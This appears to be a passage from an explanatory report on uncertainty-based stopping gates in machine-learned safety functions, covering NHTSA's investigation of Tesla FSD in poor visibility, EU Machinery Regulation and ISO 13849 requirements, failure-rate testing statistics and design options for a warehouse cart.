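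Fog impairs the driver's view as well as the camera's. If the driver can see only 100 m ahead while travelling at 30 m/s, an alert given as soon as a stationary vehicle comes into view is too late, because reacting and braking take 139 m. With the same reaction time and braking, the driver could stop within 100 m only from speeds up to about 24 m/s, or 86 km/h. The car or the driver therefore has to slow down when the fog begins, before any obstacle is in sight. NHTSA has asked whether FSD brakes or slows down before it hands over control, but the answer isn't public.

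### The limits of crash reports

Crash reports can't show how often the gate works. If FSD detects fog, warns the driver and the driver slows down, there is no crash to report. Most failures also go unreported, because a car whose camera is blinded on an empty road usually continues without hitting anything. In the nine reported crashes, visibility was poor, something was in the car's path, and nobody prevented the collision.

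It is also unknown how often glare, fog or dust impaired the cameras enough to require a warning. Nine crashes would be a rate of 1% if this happened 900 times, but one in 100,000 if it happened 900,000 times. Dividing nine by 3.2 million vehicles doesn't give this rate, because that figure counts cars equipped with FSD, however much their owners use it. NHTSA has requested monthly mileage for each driving mode, which would be a better denominator, but it wouldn't show how much of the driving took place in poor visibility.

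The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla described limitations in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Seven of the nine cases came from mandatory crash reports or the media, and two came from Tesla. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists no consumer complaints for the investigation, but a driver who never received a warning might not realise there was anything to complain about.

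Other counts can be misleadingly high. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report further deaths in crashes where Autopilot or FSD was reportedly engaged. A system being engaged doesn't establish that it caused the crash or that visibility was poor. In an earlier investigation of Autopilot, NHTSA examined 956 crashes and excluded 165 because another vehicle was at fault and 131 because the evidence was indeterminate. It found 211 in which the front of the Tesla had struck a vehicle or obstacle in its path.

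NHTSA has not established that FSD has a safety defect, and still refers to an "alleged defect" and to data that "raise concerns". A few well-documented crashes could show that the software can miss ordinary glare or warn too late, but not how often it does so. To measure the frequency, Tesla or an independent laboratory would need recordings of many drives through glare, fog and dust, including uneventful ones. People would then have to mark when the view became too poor for safe driving and compare that moment with the time of the alert.

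## What machine-safety rules ask of a stopping function

European machine-safety law covers the warehouse cart but not road vehicles such as Tesla's, which have their own legislation. If a manufacturer wants the cart's σ gate to protect people, international standards limit how often the gate may fail, and EU law determines who has to assess it before the cart goes on sale.

### When a stop is a safety function

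*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. The cart's stop is a safety function if the cart stops because someone may be in its way and the manufacturer's risk assessment relies on that stop. Stopping because it can't read a shelf label is not a safety function, since a failure to stop would endanger nobody. The same comparison of σ with a threshold could trigger either stop, so the code alone doesn't show whether a stop is a safety function.

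Under the regulation, a protective device must stop the moving parts, or prevent them from starting, if one of its components is missing or fails. A σ gate can easily do this if the camera is unplugged, but not if the camera freezes on an old image and the network still outputs a small σ. The manufacturer can't rely on an emergency stop button instead, because the regulation allows emergency stops only as a backup to other safeguards. However, if the state of the art makes a requirement impossible to meet, the manufacturer need only come as close to it as possible.

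### Dangerous failures per hour

ISO 13849-1, an international standard for the safety-related parts of machine control systems, grades safety functions by performance level, from a to e. Each level corresponds to a range for the average rate of dangerous failure. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to protect anyone, so a failure that only causes an unnecessary stop doesn't count.

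| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10 to 100 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 to 10 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 3 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 to 1 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.01 to 0.1 |

The required level depends on how badly the machine could injure someone, how often people are exposed to it and whether they can get out of the way. If a collision could cause permanent injury and people are often nearby, the standard's risk graph gives level d when they can usually avoid the machine and level e when they can't.

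ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, mainly arms. By default, its 2011 edition required their safety functions to meet level d and to be designed so that no single fault disables the protection. The 2025 revision sorts robots into classes and sets requirements function by function, with lighter requirements for small, slow robots that can exert little force. Level d remains the usual benchmark for a full-size arm, but a developer needs to look up each function in the standard. Driverless carts have their own standard, ISO 3691-4. The calculations below assume that the cart's stop must also reach level d.

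A gate's accepted error rate, such as the force sensor's 1.5%, is a share of readings and doesn't convert directly into failures per hour. Suppose the cart takes ten readings a second, or 36,000 an hour. If one reading in a million were dangerously wrong, the cart would get a dangerous reading about every 28 hours. Most of these would harm nobody, because the aisle would be clear or the next reading would correct the mistake. But if the errors came in long runs, as they might in front of a glass door, the cart could hit someone during a single run. A developer therefore has to define which sequences of errors amount to a failure before counting failures per hour.

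Designers of conventional safety circuits usually calculate failure rates instead of measuring them over millions of hours of operation. The calculation uses known data on relays and other parts, the number of redundant channels and the share of faults that self-tests catch. This doesn't work for software, because a programming error recurs whenever the same conditions do. The standard therefore controls software through rules for its development and testing. Neither approach suits a neural network well, because it has no parts with known failure rates and reviewers can't check its learned weights line by line against a specification.

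### What the EU requires of machine-learned safety functions

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It lists six categories of product that a manufacturer can't certify alone. Two concern systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". One covers these systems when they are sold separately as safety components. The other covers machines that contain them, but only the learned system in such a machine needs the stricter assessment.

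For these categories, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The manufacturer can choose between three procedures:

- The notified body examines the design, and the manufacturer then ensures that every unit matches it.
- The notified body approves and monitors the manufacturer's whole quality system.
- The notified body examines each unit individually.

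A conventional laser scanner that detects people is in a less strict group. Its manufacturer can certify it without a notified body only by following harmonised standards (European standards the EU has officially listed) that cover all the relevant requirements. In April 2026, the European Commission was still preparing the first list of such standards under the new regulation, according to draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026).

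The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it isn't clear whether the term covers the cart's network if its weights stay fixed after training. Intertek (2025), a certification company, argues that a system trained before deployment can count if its design lets it adapt its behaviour based on that learning. The law firm Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) goes further and states that any use of machine learning for safety functions requires a notified body. Neither reading is official, and a fixed network doesn't evolve in the ordinary sense. The Commission is preparing a guide, but IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, warns that the published chapters are drafts and may change. Planning for a notified body is the safer choice until the question is settled.

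The regulation also restricts self-evolving systems. The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, people must be able to correct it at all times, and the system must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions and keep them for a year. No machine may change its own settings, even while learning, if the change could create a hazard. This rule is a problem for gates that adjust their threshold in use. If the cart reset its threshold every night to accept 80% of that day's readings, a dirty lens could gradually raise the σ that counts as acceptable.

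### The 2026 amendment

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Machinery Regulation in July 2026 without changing its start date or its list of strictly assessed categories. The amendment mainly moves machinery out of the direct reach of the AI Act's detailed rules for high-risk systems. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the EU lists machinery standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the existing safety requirements still apply in full in the meantime.

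The European Trade Union Confederation criticises the change in Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, using the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague. The emergency brake never engages, and there is no record of why. The confederation argues that the change leaves machinery without equivalent AI-specific rules until 2028. However, the same amendment also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in other regulated products to 2 August 2028, so the change did not cause the delay. The Machinery Regulation's duty to record safety decisions would also help in the forklift case if the brake counted as self-evolving. But the recorded data are only for showing authorities that the machine complies, so the driver or a safety representative might never see them.

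The confederation also fears that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude such a brake from the high-risk rules. The definition adopted in July seems to include the brake, since it covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety. According to the amendment's preamble, functions meant solely for convenience or performance don't count as safety functions. But a manufacturer can't avoid the rules just by calling a σ gate a performance feature, because the definition also covers any component whose failure endangers people.

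### Three million hours without a failure

Suppose that dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a failure-free test would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

The cart therefore needs about three million hours without a failure to show that the rate is below one per million hours, the upper limit of level d. Running day and night, one cart would take 342 years and 100 carts would take about three and a half years. Level e would take ten times as long. If one failure occurs during the test, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the fleet needs 4.7 million hours in total.

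A system that meets the limit can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is half the limit, the chance of running three million hours without a failure is e^(−1.5), or 22%. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%.

The hours must also be independent and typical of later use. A hundred carts with the same network in the same building share their lighting, floor and blind spots, so their combined hours provide much less evidence than the same number of independent hours. Three million hours logged in summer provide little evidence of how the network handles low winter sun. If the developer retrains the network, the old hours no longer count unless there is a good argument that the change didn't affect safety.

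### Failures that nobody counts

The calculation assumes that somebody notices every failure. Suppose the cart overestimates the distance to a person by a metre but reports a small σ, and the person steps aside in time. The log would contain an accepted reading and an uneventful trip, so without the true distance, the developer would count that hour as failure-free.

If people notice only a fraction q of failures, noticed failures occur at a rate of qλ. A test of n hours with no noticed failures shows only that λ is below 3/(qn). If people notice one failure in ten, the cart needs 30 million test hours instead of three million. A large fleet such as Tesla's would collect those hours faster, but it wouldn't raise q. To measure q, the developer needs a reference for at least a sample of the hours, and the test has none. A second sensor can serve as the reference, but it won't reveal errors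 that both sensors share.

Engineers can get ground truth from staged tests by pushing a dummy into the cart's path at a measured distance and checking whether the cart stops in time. With no failures in n independent tests, the upper bound on the chance of failure per encounter is again about 3/n. If someone steps in front of the cart once every ten hours, keeping missed encounters below one per million hours means failing less than once in 100,000 encounters. Showing that takes 300,000 tests without a failure, or 5,000 hours at one test a minute. This is far more practical than three million hours of driving, but the result holds only for the clothes, lighting and movements included in the tests.

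### σ as the only reason to stop

A manufacturer could build the cart with a camera, a network and a σ gate as its only means of detecting people. This would save money, because a camera is cheap and may already be there for navigation. A camera is also light and small, and it can detect a load that sticks out from a shelf at head height, which a laser scanner sweeping a flat plane near the floor would miss. Some devices, such as a thin catheter, may have no room for an independent sensor.

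Proving that this design is safe can be expensive. The camera, the network, σ and the threshold all become part of the safety function, and if the network is confidently wrong, nothing else stops the cart. Suppose, with invented prices, that a safety-rated laser scanner costs €4,000 and an hour of testing costs €1 per cart. Three million hours of testing then cost as much as 750 scanners, and the developer may have to repeat part of the work after retraining. The design therefore appeals most to companies that sell many identical machines and rarely change the software.

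Availability suffers too. With no other protection, the threshold has to be strict, and the cart stops wherever the view is doubtful.

### σ behind an independent sensor or speed limit

Alternatively, a safety-rated scanner can stop the cart whenever something comes too close, regardless of the camera's output. σ can then only slow the cart. It can never raise the speed, shorten the scanner's detection zone or cancel a stop. If σ is too small, the cart drives at full speed with the scanner still active, so the manufacturer can base the safety case on the scanner and the brakes. The manufacturer doesn't have to prove a failure rate for the network as long as the risk assessment doesn't rely on the network.

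Adding a scanner can make the cart faster as well as safer. Suppose the cart has to travel 60 m at 1.5 m/s, and the camera's view is poor for 6 m of them.

| Response | Travel time |
|---|---|
| Ignore σ | 40 s |
| Slow to 0.5 m/s for the 6 m | 48 s |
| Stop and wait five minutes for a person | 340 s |
| Drive at 0.3 m/s all the way | 200 s |

With a scanner, the cart can continue slowly through the doubtful stretch. The developer can also choose the threshold by weighing lost time against smoother driving, because the scanner still provides protection if the gate wrongly accepts a reading.

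The last row is a permanent speed limit, enforced by a separate speed monitor. It works without detecting people and cuts the energy of a collision to one twenty-fifth. But the trip takes five times as long, and a heavy cart can still crush a foot at 0.3 m/s. Under the regulation, this kind of measure takes priority in principle, because manufacturers must make the design itself as safe as they can before adding protective devices.

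The scanner costs money and causes stops of its own, for instance when a loose sheet of plastic drifts into its detection zone. It also protects people only if the manufacturer sizes that zone for full speed. If the cart needs 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 1 m/s², it takes about 1.6 m to stop from 1.5 m/s but less than 0.3 m from 0.5 m/s. A 0.3 m zone in narrow aisles would therefore be long enough only if the σ-based slowdown always worked there. If it failed once, the cart would travel 0.45 m before its brakes engaged and hit a person in its path at full speed. The slowdown would be a safety function if the manufacturer relied on it to shorten the zone, and it would have to meet the requirements for one.

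The same applies to hazards outside the scanner's plane. If only the camera can detect a worker leaning into the aisle above the beam, the σ gate is again the only protection against hitting them. The manufacturer would have to add a second scanner at that height, keep people out of the aisle or prove that the gate works.
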